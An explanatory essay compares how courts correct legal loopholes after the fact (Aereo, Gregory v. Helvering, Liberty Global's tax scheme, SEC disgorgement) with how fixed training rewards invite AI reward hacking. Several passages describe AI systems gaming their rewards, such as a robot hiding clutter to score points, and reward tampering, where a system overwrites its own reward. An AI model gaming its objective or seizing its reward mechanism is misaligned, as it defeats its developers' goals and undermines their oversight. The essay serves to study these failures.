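# Courts that interpret law after the fact, and training rewards fixed in advance

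## How a court judges conduct after the fact, and how a training reward judges it in advance

A legal loophole is a way to satisfy the wording of a rule while defeating its purpose. Something similar can happen when researchers train artificial intelligence (AI) systems. They score a system's behaviour with a formula, and training shifts the behaviour toward whatever scores well, so the system sometimes gets a high score without doing the job. Researchers call this reward hacking, or specification gaming, and some explain it by comparing it to tax lawyers' use of loopholes.

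Comparisons between laws and training rewards tend to leave out the courts. When two sides disagree about how a statute applies to something one of them has done, an adjudicator (a judge, panel, tribunal or jury) settles the question after the conduct, or *ex post*. The developer of an AI system usually writes the scoring formula before the system acts, or *ex ante*. Whether this difference in timing undermines the comparison depends on how courts use their later view of the facts and on how fixed the formula really is.

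### A dispute from statute to settlement

The US Copyright Act of 1976 gives the owner of a work, such as a television programme, the exclusive right to perform it "publicly". Under the Act's Transmit Clause, that right covers transmitting a performance "to the public" by any device or process, whether people receive it at the same time or at different times.

Aereo, a company that launched in New York in 2012, sold its subscribers broadcast television over the internet without a licence from the copyright owners. According to the Supreme Court's opinion in *American Broadcasting Companies v. Aereo, Inc.* (2014), Aereo kept thousands of dime-sized antennas in a warehouse. When a subscriber picked a programme, a server assigned one antenna to that subscriber alone, saved a copy of the broadcast in the subscriber's own folder, and streamed that copy a few seconds behind the live signal. Aereo's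 lawyers argued that each transmission therefore went to only one person, which made it private.

Broadcasters sued Aereo for infringement and asked for a preliminary injunction, an order to stop while the case went on. The trial court refused, and a divided appeals court, relying on its own precedent, agreed with Aereo. The company's design had therefore worked in both courts. MediaPost's *Aereo Agrees To Pay $950,000 To Broadcasters* reports that Aereo had expanded to around a dozen markets by 2014.

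Then the Supreme Court reversed, by six votes to three, on 25 June 2014, according to SCOTUSblog's *American Broadcasting Companies, Inc. v. Aereo, Inc*. The majority first asked whether Aereo "performed" or only supplied equipment with which its subscribers did. Justice Breyer conceded in his opinion that the Act's language alone does not clearly answer this, but he found the answer "unmistakable" when the Act is read in light of its purpose, which he drew from its history. In 1968 and again in 1974, the Court had held that early cable companies, which picked up broadcasts with their own antennas and relayed them by cable to people's homes, did not perform the programmes they carried. Congress rewrote the Act in 1976 in large part to overturn those two decisions, and the majority saw Aereo as a cable company that used different equipment.

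The majority objected that if Aereo's reading of "publicly" was right, every cable company could escape the Act by changing its equipment. It also noted that the Transmit Clause covers people who receive a performance "at different times", which makes little sense if one performance can only ever mean one transmission. Three of the nine justices dissented, comparing Aereo to a copy shop that gives its patrons a library card. They argued that the subscriber chooses what to copy, so the subscriber performs. The appeals court had also sided with Aereo, on the ground that each transmission was private. Nobody in 2012 could have known the outcome just by reading the Act.

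The remedy was poor because the broadcasters ended Aereo's business but recovered almost none of the money they claimed. Aereo filed for bankruptcy in November 2014 and agreed to pay them $950,000. TheWrap's *Aereo to Pay Broadcasters $950,000 Over Copyright Claims* puts their claims at more than $99 million, and MediaPost puts them at $108 million, so they recovered less than 1% of what they claimed. The bankruptcy judge approved the deal in May 2015, as Scurria (2015) reported in *Aereo's Ch. 11 Copyright Deal With Broadcasters Wins Nod*.

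The ruling came in 2014, and the settlement closed litigation that began in 2012. The justices declared what the 1976 Act already meant rather than creating a duty that began on the day of judgment, so the broadcasters could press claims over programmes that Aereo had streamed while two courts were declining to stop it. A court's interpretation of a statute usually applies to past conduct, within legal limits, whereas a legislature's amendment usually changes the law only for the future.

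### Rules and standards

Legal scholars distinguish between rules and standards. *Rules Versus Standards* (Kaplow, 1992), an economic analysis of how to write laws, defines the difference by when the law gets its content. Lawmakers give a rule its content before people act, while an adjudicator gives a standard its content afterwards, in deciding a case. "Do not drive faster than 55 miles an hour" is a rule, and "Do not drive at an unreasonable speed" is a standard. Under the standard, a driver learns exactly what was required on a wet night only when a court decides the case.

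In both cases the police and the court act after the driving. With the speed limit, they only have to determine how fast the car was going, but with the standard, the court must also decide what speed the law allowed.

Kaplow separates when a law's content is decided from how detailed the law is, two things people easily confuse. A rule can be a single number or a forty-page schedule, and a court applying a standard can weigh one circumstance or twenty. *General Characteristics of Rules* (Kaplow, 2012) likewise separates how finely a law distinguishes among kinds of behaviour from when somebody makes those distinctions.

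The choice between rules and standards depends partly on how much work each requires. Rules typically take more work to create, because someone has to think the cases through in advance. Standards take more work to use, both for people trying to work out what they may do and for the adjudicator who applies them to past conduct. When people can easily work out how a rule applies to them, they are more likely to follow it than a standard whose content isn't yet settled. A court that supplies the meaning later can catch a scheme the drafters never imagined, but people have less guidance in the meantime.

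A recent insider-trading case shows how long it can take for courts to settle whether conduct was lawful. Matthew Panuwat, an executive at the biopharma company Medivation, held confidential information about his employer and traded in the securities of a different company, Incyte. The US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) sued in 2021 over this "shadow trading", and a jury found Panuwat liable in 2024. Akin Gump's *Both Sides Receive Skepticism from Ninth Circuit in SEC v. Panuwat Oral Argument* (2026) reports that the appeals judges were sceptical of both sides.

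Many statutes mix the two forms. The Copyright Act contains long, exact provisions on the fees cable companies pay, but it does not define "the public". Aereo's lawyers treated the phrase as a precise rule, under which a transmission to one person could never count as a transmission to the public. The majority treated the meaning of the phrase as still open and decided it themselves.

### How training uses a reward

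In AI training, the nearest thing to a statute is the reward function, the rule that scores a system's behaviour. A system's policy is its learned way of choosing an action in each situation. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) describes training as a search over policies. The system acts, the reward function assigns the result a number, and the training procedure adjusts the policy to make high-scoring behaviour more likely. Over many rounds, the policy moves toward whatever the function scores highest.

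*AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a household robot. It might earn positive reward for bringing a mug closer to the sink and negative reward for breaking it. Its owner wants a clean house with everything where it belongs. If the reward function measures visible clutter instead, the robot may learn to hide things in the wrong cabinets and under tables.

Suppose twelve items lie on the floor and the robot has ten minutes. It takes the robot 100 seconds to put an item where it belongs and 50 seconds to push it under the sofa. At the end, a camera records the floor, and the robot earns one point for each item that is out of sight. The owner cares how many items are in their proper place.

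| Stage of training | Items put away | Items under the sofa | Reward | Items in their proper place |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 2 | 0 | 2 | 2 |
| Middle | 6 | 0 | 6 | 6 |
| Late | 4 | 4 | 8 | 4 |
| End | 0 | 12 | 12 | 0 |

At first the reward and progress toward the owner's goal rise together, and anyone watching the score would think the training a success. But the robot can properly put away at most six items in 600 seconds. To score more than six points it has to use the sofa, where it earns a point every 50 seconds instead of every 100 at the cupboard. The score doesn't distinguish between the two places, so training shifts the robot to the sofa. Between the middle and the end of training, the reward doubles and the number of items in place drops to zero.

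This is reward hacking in the exact sense, where the proxy (what the function measures) goes up while the true objective (what it stands for) goes down. Bengio and colleagues describe the same pattern in general terms, with a true goal A that is hard to write down and a practical approximation B. Optimizing B improves A for a while, but then the correlation breaks and A falls. They illustrate this with an old story, which they admit is apocryphal, about a nail factory that made many tiny, useless nails when its quota was set by number and a few enormous ones when it was set by weight. They add that a more capable system is more likely to reach the point where A falls, because it is better at finding the highest-scoring behaviour.

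This happens outside toy cases too. Dharna and colleagues, who call unexpected behaviour commonplace in modern AI, collected 26 accounts of it from the work of more than a hundred researchers. Many describe systems that satisfied a reward as written but defeated its purpose. These anecdotes cannot show how often this happens, but they show the same pattern in very different kinds of system.

In Kaplow's terms the reward function in the robot example is a rule, and a very pure one. The camera takes its picture after the robot has acted, just as the police measure a car's speed after the driver has put a foot down. What counts as a point, though, was settled before the robot moved, and no one reopens that question when the picture arrives. (Not every reward is like this: developers also train models to do the scoring, and they revise rewards that go wrong.)

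### The comparison as AI researchers make it

Bengio and colleagues compare an AI system trained on an imperfect reward to a corporation. A corporation's reward is profit, and society intends it to earn that profit while obeying the law. But laws, like reward functions, are never precise enough, because no one can spell out the exponentially growing number of cases needed to rule out everything unacceptable. A corporation may hire a large team of lawyers to find the gaps, as in legal tax avoidance, and Bengio and colleagues see the same phenomenon when an AI system finds gaps in its reward.

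The comparison also includes corporations that break the law in ways the authorities cannot detect. That case seems different to me, at least legally, because an undetected crime violates both the letter and the spirit of the law.

A corporation might also go beyond exploiting gaps in the law and try to influence the legal process directly. Bengio and colleagues compare this to reward tampering, in which an AI system takes control of the mechanism that delivers its reward. A trainer can teach a bear cub tricks by giving it fish, but the grown bear can take the fish from the trainer's hand and no longer needs to do the tricks. An AI system's reward is a number in a computer's memory, and a system able to overwrite that number would not need to satisfy even the letter of its reward function. When Bengio and colleagues wrote, they could point only to weak forms of reward tampering, in scenarios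 that researchers had designed to elicit it.

In the passage, the corporation treats the law as a possible fine or forced closure, one more cost to set against profit. Courts barely appear, and no judge looks at the finished scheme and asks what the statute was for.

### What a court can do that a fixed reward cannot

A court can judge conduct after learning the facts. Congress did not have to foresee warehouses of tiny antennas in 1976, because the justices could examine the actual system and ask about whatever seemed to matter, including how the service looked to a subscriber. A reward function also receives information about what happened, but only what its designer thought to collect. In the robot example, the camera faces the floor, so if the designer did not think of the sofa beforehand, the score cannot take account of it.

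A court can also consider a law's purpose. The majority in *Aereo* found the language of the 1976 Copyright Act unclear on one point and used the Act's history to decide it. A fixed reward function is computed without any such history. Even if the designer wrote down that the goal was a tidy house, that note would not affect the score.

A court can also take away what a wrongdoer gained. A clear recent example is the Supreme Court's securities case *Sripetch v. Securities and Exchange Commission* (2026). Ongkaruck Sripetch ran fraudulent schemes involving at least 20 penny-stock companies. Some of the schemes were "pump and dump" operations, which involve buying cheap shares, promoting them, and selling when the price rises. In a case that began in 2020, the SEC asked for over $4.1 million in disgorgement, a court order to give up the net profit of a wrong. Sripetch objected that the SEC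 had no evidence that investors had lost money.

The Supreme Court held unanimously on 4 June 2026 that the SEC did not need to show that victims had lost money to obtain disgorgement, because the remedy is based on the wrongdoer's gain. Courts of equity have traditionally taken away a wrongdoer's profit even when the victim is no poorer. Sripetch must repay over $3 million, and the SEC obtained $6.1 billion through disgorgement under President Biden, according to The Daily Record's *Supreme Court backs SEC in fight over ‘disgorgement’ power* (2026). Sripetch's case involved ordinary fraud rather than a clever reading of a statute, so it establishes how far the remedy reaches but doesn't show that courts often use it against loopholes. As *Aereo* shows, the money may also be gone by the time a court rules.

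In training, a reward takes effect as soon as the procedure uses it to adjust the policy. Bengio and colleagues note that a trained system keeps acting for the rewards its training led it to expect, even if it no longer receives any. A developer who discovers the hidden clutter can discard the policy and train a new one, but the reward function itself is fixed and has no step that cancels points once someone finds out how the robot earned them.

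Finally, a court gives reasons, and the reasons shape later cases. Sripetch's argument came from an earlier opinion, *Liu v. SEC* (2020), in which the Court said that disgorgement must be "awarded for victims". Appeals courts then disagreed about whether a victim had to have lost money. The First and Ninth Circuits held that loss was not required, and the Second held that it was. The 2026 opinion explains what the phrase in *Liu* meant. Cadigan, Shah and Skey (2026) point out in *Supreme Court Rejects Investor Loss Requirement for SEC Disgorgement* that the answer is now the same across the country. Anyone considering a similar scheme can read the opinion before acting. A reward is only a number. It changes the policy that earned it, but it comes with no explanation that a designer or another system could apply to a new case.

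Five views of what all this does to the comparison run through the rest of the discussion:

- Courts correct loopholes after the fact, so someone who games a statute can lose the gain in a way that a system gaming a fixed reward does not.
- The written text limits what courts can correct, so some loopholes survive even when the judge can see exactly what is going on.
- Law is only a prediction of what courts will decide, as the school called legal realism is often taken to hold, and so there is no separate legal text for anyone to game.
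- The gaming moves from the text to the judge, because people who can no longer profit from the wording will work on who decides the case and what that person sees.
- Training rewards are less fixed than the contrast assumes, since developers rewrite them and increasingly leave the scoring to models that exercise something like judgment.

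## The view that courts correct loopholes after the fact

US tax cases are the best support for the view that courts correct loopholes after the fact. Since the Supreme Court's decision in *Gregory v. Helvering* (1935), judges have refused tax benefits to people who followed the wording of the tax code but made their transactions only to reduce their taxes.

Evelyn Gregory owned a company that held valuable shares in another business. She wanted to sell the shares, but if her company had transferred them directly to her, she would have owed tax on a dividend. The tax code did not tax shares that an owner received under a plan of "reorganization". Gregory therefore formed a new company, moved the shares into it, and dissolved it within days, so that the shares passed to her.

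The paperwork met the terms of the code, and the justices accepted that taxpayers may reduce or avoid tax by any means the law permits. But they decided that what Gregory had done was not "the thing which the statute intended". The new company had carried on no other business, and nobody had intended it to.

Later courts built the economic substance doctrine on *Gregory*. Where the doctrine applies, a transaction earns no tax benefit unless it has a real economic effect and a real non-tax purpose. Congress wrote the doctrine into the tax code in 2010, as section 7701(o). In April 2026 the Court of Appeals for the Tenth Circuit applied that section to a scheme involving billions of dollars of income.

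### Two gaps in the 2017 tax act

Liberty Global, Inc. is a telecommunications company based in Denver, with a British parent, Liberty Global plc. In 2018 the American company controlled a majority of a Belgian company, Telenet Group Holding (Telenet Holding). It planned to sell that stake to its British parent at a gain of $2.4 billion and pay no US tax on the gain.

The plan relied on two parts of the Tax Cuts and Jobs Act of 2017. Section 245A lets an American corporation deduct the dividends it receives from a foreign company in which it owns at least 10%. The Act also created a yearly tax on global intangible low-taxed income (GILTI), which covers some of the earnings of foreign companies that Americans control, whether or not those companies pay a dividend. In his *Order on Plaintiff's Motion for Summary Judgment* (2022), Judge R. Brooke Jackson of the U.S. District Court for the District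 of Colorado concluded from the legislative history that Congress meant the deduction to cover only earnings exempt from GILTI. Otherwise some foreign income would escape US tax.

Accounts of the loophole differ because the Act left two gaps between these provisions. One arose because the deduction was available for dividends after 31 December 2017, but GILTI began only with a foreign company's first tax year starting after that date. If the company's tax year started on 1 July, its American owners had six months in 2018 when they could take the deduction and did not yet owe GILTI. Jackson described this in 2022 as the gap the Treasury was trying to close, and the law firm Davis Polk also uses it to explain Liberty Global's plan.

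The other gap arose because Americans owe GILTI on a foreign company's earnings only if they own the company on the last day of its tax year. If they sell it to a foreign buyer a few days earlier, nobody owes GILTI for that year, yet the earnings can still support the deduction. In the Tenth Circuit's *Liberty Global, Inc. v. United States of America* (2026), the majority identified this as the gap the company set out to exploit. That fits the sale date of 28 December 2018, three days before the end of the year.

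### Project Soy

In June 2018 the accounting firm Deloitte brought the idea to Liberty Global, which developed it with its advisers under the code name Project Soy. The final plan was the sixteenth version.

US tax law treats the gain on a sale like this as a dividend only up to the foreign company's "earnings and profits", a tax measure of what the company could pay out to its owners. Telenet Holding had far too little. Liberty Global's share of its earnings and profits was about $98 million, against a gain of $2.4 billion, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Notice of Amended Complaint* (2022). The first three steps of Project Soy, which involved Telenet Holding's operating business, Telenet Group, produced the rest of what was needed.

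| Step | Date in 2018 | What the companies did | Effect for US tax |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 25–26 December | Telenet Group cancelled €4.28 billion of its capital, which gave Telenet Holding a claim against it | None yet, because US tax law treated the two as one company |
| 2 | 25–26 December | Telenet Holding took over a financing company from its own subsidiary for $4 | Loans from the financing company to Telenet Group now counted as Telenet Holding's own |
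| 3 | 25–26 December | Telenet Group changed its legal form and issued €4.28 billion of "profit certificates" to Telenet Holding | Telenet Group became a separate company, so the loans and certificates counted, and Telenet Holding gained about $4.8 billion of earnings and profits |
| 4 | 28 December | Liberty Global's affiliate sold its stake in Telenet Holding to the British parent | Liberty Global treated the $2.4 billion gain as a dividend and deducted all of it |

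The third step is strange because it created what lawyers in the case called "springing-to-life debt". A shopkeeper who writes herself an IOU creates no debt, because she is both borrower and lender. If her shop then becomes a separate company, the same IOU becomes a debt between two parties, and the tax code has rules about it. All the transactions were between related companies, and $4.8 billion of earnings appeared without any payment from an outside customer or lender.

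Liberty Global would ordinarily have owed GILTI tax on those earnings, which would have made the scheme pointless. But because of the sale on 28 December, Telenet Holding had no American shareholder on the 31st, so the earnings went untaxed. They were still large enough to turn the gain into a deductible dividend.

### The regulation that tried to close the gap

While Liberty Global was still revising Project Soy, advisers told its executives that the Treasury could issue regulations until the end of June 2019 and make them apply from 1 January 2018. A Treasury official discussed the need for such regulations in October 2018, but the company still went ahead with the project.

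On 18 June 2019, days before its deadline, the Treasury issued a temporary regulation that limited the deduction. Liberty Global's original tax return for 2018 complied with it. The company reported almost $2 billion of the new earnings as GILTI, paid the tax, and deducted only about $360 million. Two months later it filed an amended return with no GILTI and the full $2.4 billion deduction, on the grounds that the regulation was invalid.

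In November 2020, on the tax authority's deadline for missing documents, Liberty Global sued for a refund instead of supplying them. According to Tax Notes' *Telecommunications Company Seeks $109 Million Tax Refund*, the company sought about $104.5 million in tax, $2.2 million in penalties it had already paid, and $2.6 million in interest.

Judge Jackson struck the regulation down in April 2022. Federal agencies must normally publish a proposed rule and let the public comment before they adopt it, and the Treasury had skipped that step. It argued that advance notice would have encouraged more companies to rush through the same transactions. Jackson shared that concern but thought the Treasury had enough time to take comments. A comment period takes thirty days, and even if the Treasury had learned of these schemes only in October 2018, it still had about seven months. He added that a retroactive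 rule would have applied to the transactions whenever it came out, so there was less need to hurry.

This was the legal equivalent of a developer patching a reward function after seeing the exploit, and it failed. If only the written rules had mattered, Liberty Global would have won at this point. But Jackson granted its motion only in part, because he had not yet decided whether Project Soy complied with the underlying tax law.

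### How the court denied the deduction

Under section 7701(o), a transaction has economic substance only if it passes two tests. It must meaningfully change the taxpayer's economic position apart from federal income tax effects, and the taxpayer must have had a substantial purpose for it apart from those effects. Before 2010, some appeals courts required both tests and others only one, and Congress wrote the section partly to end that disagreement.

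Liberty Global conceded both prongs, admitting that none of the first three steps meaningfully changed its economic position and that each "served no substantial non-tax purpose". It initially said the steps also had consequences under Belgian company law, but dropped that point at the hearing. In the U.S. District Court for the District of Colorado's *Order on Cross-Motions for Summary Judgment* (2023), Jackson explained why he would not have accepted it anyway. A company representative had testified that nobody mentioned the changes in Belgian law when the board met to approve Project Soy, and that the lawyers raised them only at a much later meeting. The company also suggested that the profit certificates gave Telenet Holding priority in payments from Telenet Group, but Telenet Holding already owned Telenet Group and so did not need priority.

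The drafters of the 2017 Act could not have written a test that depended on what was said at that board meeting. Jackson could consider those remarks because he decided the case five years later, with sworn testimony before him.

The government made a concession too. On appeal, it did not dispute that Project Soy mechanically complied with the tax code. Liberty Global did not argue that Congress had wanted companies to use the deduction this way, so the scheme is an unusually clear example of a loophole.

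That left the narrow legal question of whether the doctrine was relevant to Project Soy, because section 7701(o) covers only transactions to which the doctrine "is relevant". Liberty Global argued that it was not. The company said that courts could not use the doctrine to override tax statutes whose terms a company had met, and that several of the project's steps, such as changing a company's legal form, were basic business transactions that Congress had meant to leave alone.

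The Tenth Circuit rejected both arguments on 21 April 2026, by two votes to one. On the first, the majority relied on *Gregory* and the many later cases in which courts had disregarded transactions that complied with the literal terms of the code. Congress had defined the doctrine in section 7701(o) as the one those courts had developed, so the majority concluded that literal compliance was not a defence. It held that the doctrine is relevant when a taxpayer mechanically uses the code to obtain a benefit that Congress did not intend. The majority accepted that Congress can grant a tax benefit for transactions with no economic substance, but found no sign that it had chosen to do so in the 2017 Act.

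On the second argument, the majority considered Project Soy as a whole. The steps took place over four days, and the company had admitted that it would probably not have taken the first three without the fourth. Each step might have passed if tested by itself.

The majority also wrote that if including a basic business transaction could protect a complex scheme, taxpayers and their lawyers would soon learn to include one. The judges chose their reading of the law partly by considering how people would game the alternative. The designer of a reward function can do the same, but has to do it before seeing any of the schemes.

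Judge Eid dissented, arguing that the doctrine applies only to tax provisions that themselves depend on economic reality. The US Tax Court had held in *Patel v. Commissioner* (2025) that whether the doctrine is relevant is a separate question from its two prongs. In August 2026 the Tenth Circuit refused to rehear the case, though three of its twelve active judges voted for rehearing.

Commentators differ on whether the court also punished the company. The law firm Proskauer reports that the Tenth Circuit "imposed a 40% penalty", but the opinion contains no penalty. The court affirmed a judgment that Liberty Global was not entitled to its deduction, and therefore not to its refund. In a separate lawsuit filed in October 2022, the U.S. Department of Justice claimed a further $236.6 million in tax and a 20% penalty on that sum, about $47.3 million. According to Law360's *USA v. Liberty Global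 Inc* (2022), the two sides still disagreed about the amount in February 2024.

*Liberty Global* is strong evidence that a court can deny the benefit of a scheme that followed the wording, even after the agency in charge had failed to close the gap by regulation. It is weaker evidence that courts can identify a statute's purpose when someone contests it, because the company never challenged Jackson's account of what Congress wanted and conceded both prongs of the test. Proskauer and Davis Polk both complain that the opinion gives little guidance for other transactions. A company that had kept better records of its business reasons, as Davis Polk now advises its clients to do, would have been harder to defeat in court.

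### Standards that fill gaps when a case arises

Congress seems to have expected courts to play this part. The majority quoted a 2010 report in which a House committee acknowledged that a tax system made only of strict rules is "incapable of preventing all unintended consequences" and endorsed the courts' practice of supplementing the rules with broader standards against tax avoidance. The government made a similar point in its brief defending the regulation (reproduced in Tax Notes' *Government Argues Dividends Received Deduction Regs Are Valid*, 2022), quoting an earlier court's remark that the tax system gives many clever people a strong incentive to game it and that even the smartest drafters cannot "anticipate every device".

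In Kaplow's terms, section 245A is a rule, and the economic substance doctrine is a standard that lets a judge deal with schemes the drafters missed.

Some researchers who want AI systems to learn from law make the same argument about objectives in general. The parties to a contract cannot foresee everything, so every contract has gaps. Words such as "reasonable" and "material" fill those gaps when a real situation comes up. A speed limit of 60 miles an hour works badly for a driver rushing a dying passenger to hospital, while a duty to drive reasonably can take the passenger into account. Writing a reward function is like drafting a complete contract, because the developer has to set a value for every action in every situation in advance. These researchers think that is impossible outside the simplest environments and would rather give AI systems an understanding of legal standards.

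This supports the view that standards do something fixed rules cannot, but it does not quite support the view that courts make the difference. Under the proposal, the AI system would learn standards from past cases and apply them itself before acting, without waiting for a ruling. It would benefit from earlier judges' hindsight, but not from a judge's review of its own conduct.

Suppose such a system had advised Liberty Global in 2018. It could have learned from *Gregory* and eighty years of later decisions, and it might well have predicted that a court would reject Project Soy. But the dissenting judge had read the same decisions and thought the company should win. A court can settle a disagreement like that for the parties, while a system that has learned from the earlier cases can only make its best guess.

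### Taking back the gain

Denying a deduction is a simple remedy. Liberty Global had already paid some of the tax, so the court only had to refuse a refund. When a wrongdoer has made money from other people, a court may have to order a payment. Disgorgement is the order that most directly removes the benefit.

The SEC obtained disgorgement from the 1970s onwards without any statute that expressly provided for it. According to the Supreme Court, the sums often exceeded the defendant's profits, and much of the money went to the US Treasury. In *Liu v. SEC* (2020), the Court kept the remedy but limited it to the defendant's net profits after legitimate expenses, and required that the money be "awarded for victims". If a fraudster takes in 150 and has 50 of legitimate expenses, a court can take at most 100. Congress added disgorgement to the SEC's statutory powers about six months later.

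In *Sripetch*, the penny-stock case of June 2026, the Court held that investors can be victims without having lost money. Justice Gorsuch explained that disgorgement is measured by the wrongdoer's gain because it puts the wrongdoer back where he would have been without the wrong. Damages do this for the injured person, so they are measured by his loss.

Gorsuch illustrated this with some old property cases. In a Kentucky case from 1936, a man opened a cave to tourists, and about a third of it turned out to lie under his neighbour's land. The neighbour could not get into the cave from his own property and had lost nothing, but the court gave him a third of the profits. In a Virginia case from 1946, a company had a right to carry coal from one tract across a man's land, and it also used its railway to carry coal from elsewhere. The landowner admitted that he was hardly any worse off, but he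 recovered $500 for the benefit the company had taken.

If disgorgement were measured by victims' losses, both defendants would have kept their profit. Sripetch argued that disgorgement is supposed to restore the status quo. The Court replied that such cases involve two, the wrongdoer's earlier position and the victim's, and that equity prefers to restore the wrongdoer's. This matters for loopholes because a clever scheme often spreads the loss across so many people that no individual could prove one.

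The Court did not decide whether the power that Congress added after *Liu* allows the SEC to keep the money for the government when it could go to investors, or what should happen when it is not feasible to find and pay them. It also did not decide whether the SEC can obtain disgorgement for a violation that invades no investor's legally protected interests. It assumed without deciding that the remedy still follows the traditional rules of equity. Justice Thomas, who agreed with the result, wrote separately that defendants should now have a right to a jury trial when the SEC seeks disgorgement.

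One of those rules is that equity does not impose penalties. Disgorgement can therefore take all of a wrongdoer's profit but no more, and the government has to use some other power if it wants to go further.

### What a scheme is worth when a court may strike it down

Someone deciding whether to try a scheme doesn't know how a court will rule, so the ceiling makes a large difference. Suppose a scheme gains 100 if it survives, and a court has a 30% chance of striking it down.

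If the court's only remedy is to take back the gain, the schemer has a 70% chance of keeping 100 and a 30% chance of ending up with nothing, so the scheme is worth 0.7 × 100 = 70 on average. If the court also imposes a penalty of 40, the average falls to (0.7 × 100) − (0.3 × 40) = 58.

In general, if *G* is the gain, *F* the further penalty and *p* the chance of being struck down, the scheme is worth

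(1 − *p*) × *G* − *p* × *F*.

The scheme stops paying when *p*, the chance that it fails, exceeds *G* / (*G* + *F*), where *G* is the gain and *F* is the penalty. With a gain of 100 and a penalty of 40, that threshold is 100/140, or about 71%. With no penalty it is 100%, so the scheme is worth trying unless it is certain to fail. A setup cost of 5 would lower that 100% only slightly, to 95%.

| Chance of being struck down | Gain taken back only | Further penalty of 20 | Further penalty of 40 |
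|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 90 | 88 | 86 |
| 30% | 70 | 64 | 58 |
| 50% | 50 | 40 | 30 |
| 70% | 30 | 16 | 2 |
| 80% | 20 | 4 | −12 |
| 90% | 10 | −8 | −26 |

The penalties in the table correspond to those in US tax law, which adds 20% of the unpaid tax when a transaction lacks economic substance, or 40% if the taxpayer did not adequately disclose it. The taxpayer cannot avoid the penalty by showing good faith. Even so, at a 30% chance of failure, neither rate comes close to making the scheme lose money on average, which would take a penalty of about 233, more than twice the gain.

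The figures in Liberty Global's case point the same way. By the company's account it owed about $132 million for 2018, after the refund it was claiming. The government put the correct figure at about $473 million. Success would therefore have saved the company about $341 million. If it loses both lawsuits, it will owe the full tax and a penalty of about $47 million. On those numbers, and leaving aside interest and fees, Project Soy was worth trying unless the chance of defeat was above 88%. (The penalty is small next to the saving partly because the company had paid much of the tax on its first return, and the 20% applies only to what was still unpaid.)

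So taking back the gain does not deter by itself when detection is uncertain. Suppose the 30% arises because the tax authority finds and challenges 40% of such schemes and wins three-quarters of those cases (0.4 × 0.75 = 30%). If judges then struck down every scheme that reached them, the chance would rise only to 40%, because better judging helps only with the cases that someone brings. The scheme would still be worth 60 if the court merely took back the gain, and 44 with the penalty of 40. These sums also assume that the court rules at once. A schemer who can use the money for years before the ruling does even better.

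The same arithmetic applies in training. In the household example, the robot always kept the points it earned by hiding clutter under the sofa. Suppose the developer added an inspector, acting as a court, who checks under the sofa in 30% of the runs and cancels the points for anything found there. An item under the sofa would now earn an average of 0.7 points for 50 seconds of work, while an item in the cupboard earns 1 point for 100 seconds. In ten minutes, the robot would average 8.4 points using the sofa and 6 using the cupboard. Because training favours whatever scores highest on average, the robot would still learn to use the sofa. The inspector would have to check more than half of the runs, or take away more points than the robot had gained, before putting things away scored higher.

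## The view that the written text limits what courts can correct

The calculations above assume that a court may strike down any scheme it recognizes as exploiting a statute. Textualists, who read a statute by the ordinary meaning of its words, disagree. They think a judge may have to let a scheme stand even when the judge understands exactly how it exploits the statute and is fairly sure that Congress would have disliked it. If they are right, a statute is more like a fixed reward function than *Gregory* suggests, because only the legislature may rewrite it.

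Purposivists read a statute in light of what the legislature meant it to achieve. Like textualists, they start from the words and accept that words need context. The two camps disagree when someone has complied with the wording and the result looks like a mistake.

### Authority and fair notice

One argument for textualism is that legislatures make the law, and they do so by enacting a text. In the United States, both houses of Congress pass a set of words and the president signs them. Nobody votes on a purpose, and members often support the same bill for opposite reasons. Suppose half of a legislature wants to ban pesticides near rivers, the other half wants no ban, and they settle on a ban within 50 metres. A farmer who sprays at 51 metres harms the river that the law was supposed to protect, but a judge who extended the ban to that farmer would give one side more than it won in the vote.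 The Supreme Court made this point in *Rodriguez v. United States* (1987), writing that "no legislation pursues its purposes at all costs".

The other argument is that people who have to obey the law should have fair notice of what it requires. Judge Jeffrey Sutton (2017) opened his opinion in *Summa Holdings Inc. v. Commissioner* with the emperor Caligula, who posted his tax laws in such small print and so high up that his subjects could not read them. Sutton asked what use it is to publish a tax code if the tax collector can undo transactions that follow it.

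### How criminal law limits surprise

Fair notice matters most when the penalty is prison. The US Constitution forbids *ex post facto* laws, which punish people for acts that were innocent when they did them, or raise the punishment afterwards. The ban applies to legislatures, so it does not by itself stop a court from doing the same thing through a new interpretation. The Supreme Court addressed this problem in *Bouie v. City of Columbia* (1964). Two Black students had sat down in a South Carolina drugstore's restaurant and refused to leave when staff told them to. The state's trespass law covered people who entered after the owner had forbidden it, but nobody had forbidden the students to enter. South Carolina's highest court read the law to also cover staying after being told to leave. The Supreme Court threw out the convictions because the students could not have foreseen that reading.

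A second protection is the rule against vagueness. If ordinary people cannot tell what a criminal statute forbids, a court must refuse to enforce it. In *Johnson v. United States* (2015) the Supreme Court struck down a clause that lengthened sentences for people whose earlier crimes carried "a serious potential risk of physical injury to another". Judges had disagreed for years about which crimes qualified.

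Lenity is the practice of reading a doubtful criminal statute in the defendant's favour. In *McBoyle v. United States* (1931), a trial court had sentenced William McBoyle to three years in prison for moving a stolen aeroplane from Illinois to Oklahoma. The statute covered cars, lorries, motorcycles and "any other self-propelled vehicle not designed for running on rails". An aeroplane arguably fits those words, but Justice Oliver Wendell Holmes held that the statute did not cover it, because most people picture a vehicle as something that runs on land. He accepted that Congress would very likely have chosen broader words if it had thought of aircraft. Congress added aircraft to the statute in 1945, too late to affect McBoyle's case.

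The justices were like a developer who finds that a robot has hidden clutter under the sofa, but must let the robot keep its points and can change the formula only for the next one. The rule of lenity is weaker than it appears in *McBoyle*, though, because the Supreme Court has often said that it applies only when serious doubt remains after judges have tried every other method of interpretation.

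### Why tax and civil law leave courts more room

The ban on *ex post facto* laws applies to punishment, not to orders to pay tax owed. *James v. United States* (1961) illustrates the difference. Eugene James, a union official, had embezzled more than $738,000 and had not reported it as income. In 1946 the Supreme Court had ruled that embezzled money was not taxable income. In James's case the Court overruled that decision, so embezzled money became taxable, but it threw out his conviction for tax evasion because he could not have wilfully evaded a tax that the Court itself had said embezzlers did not owe.

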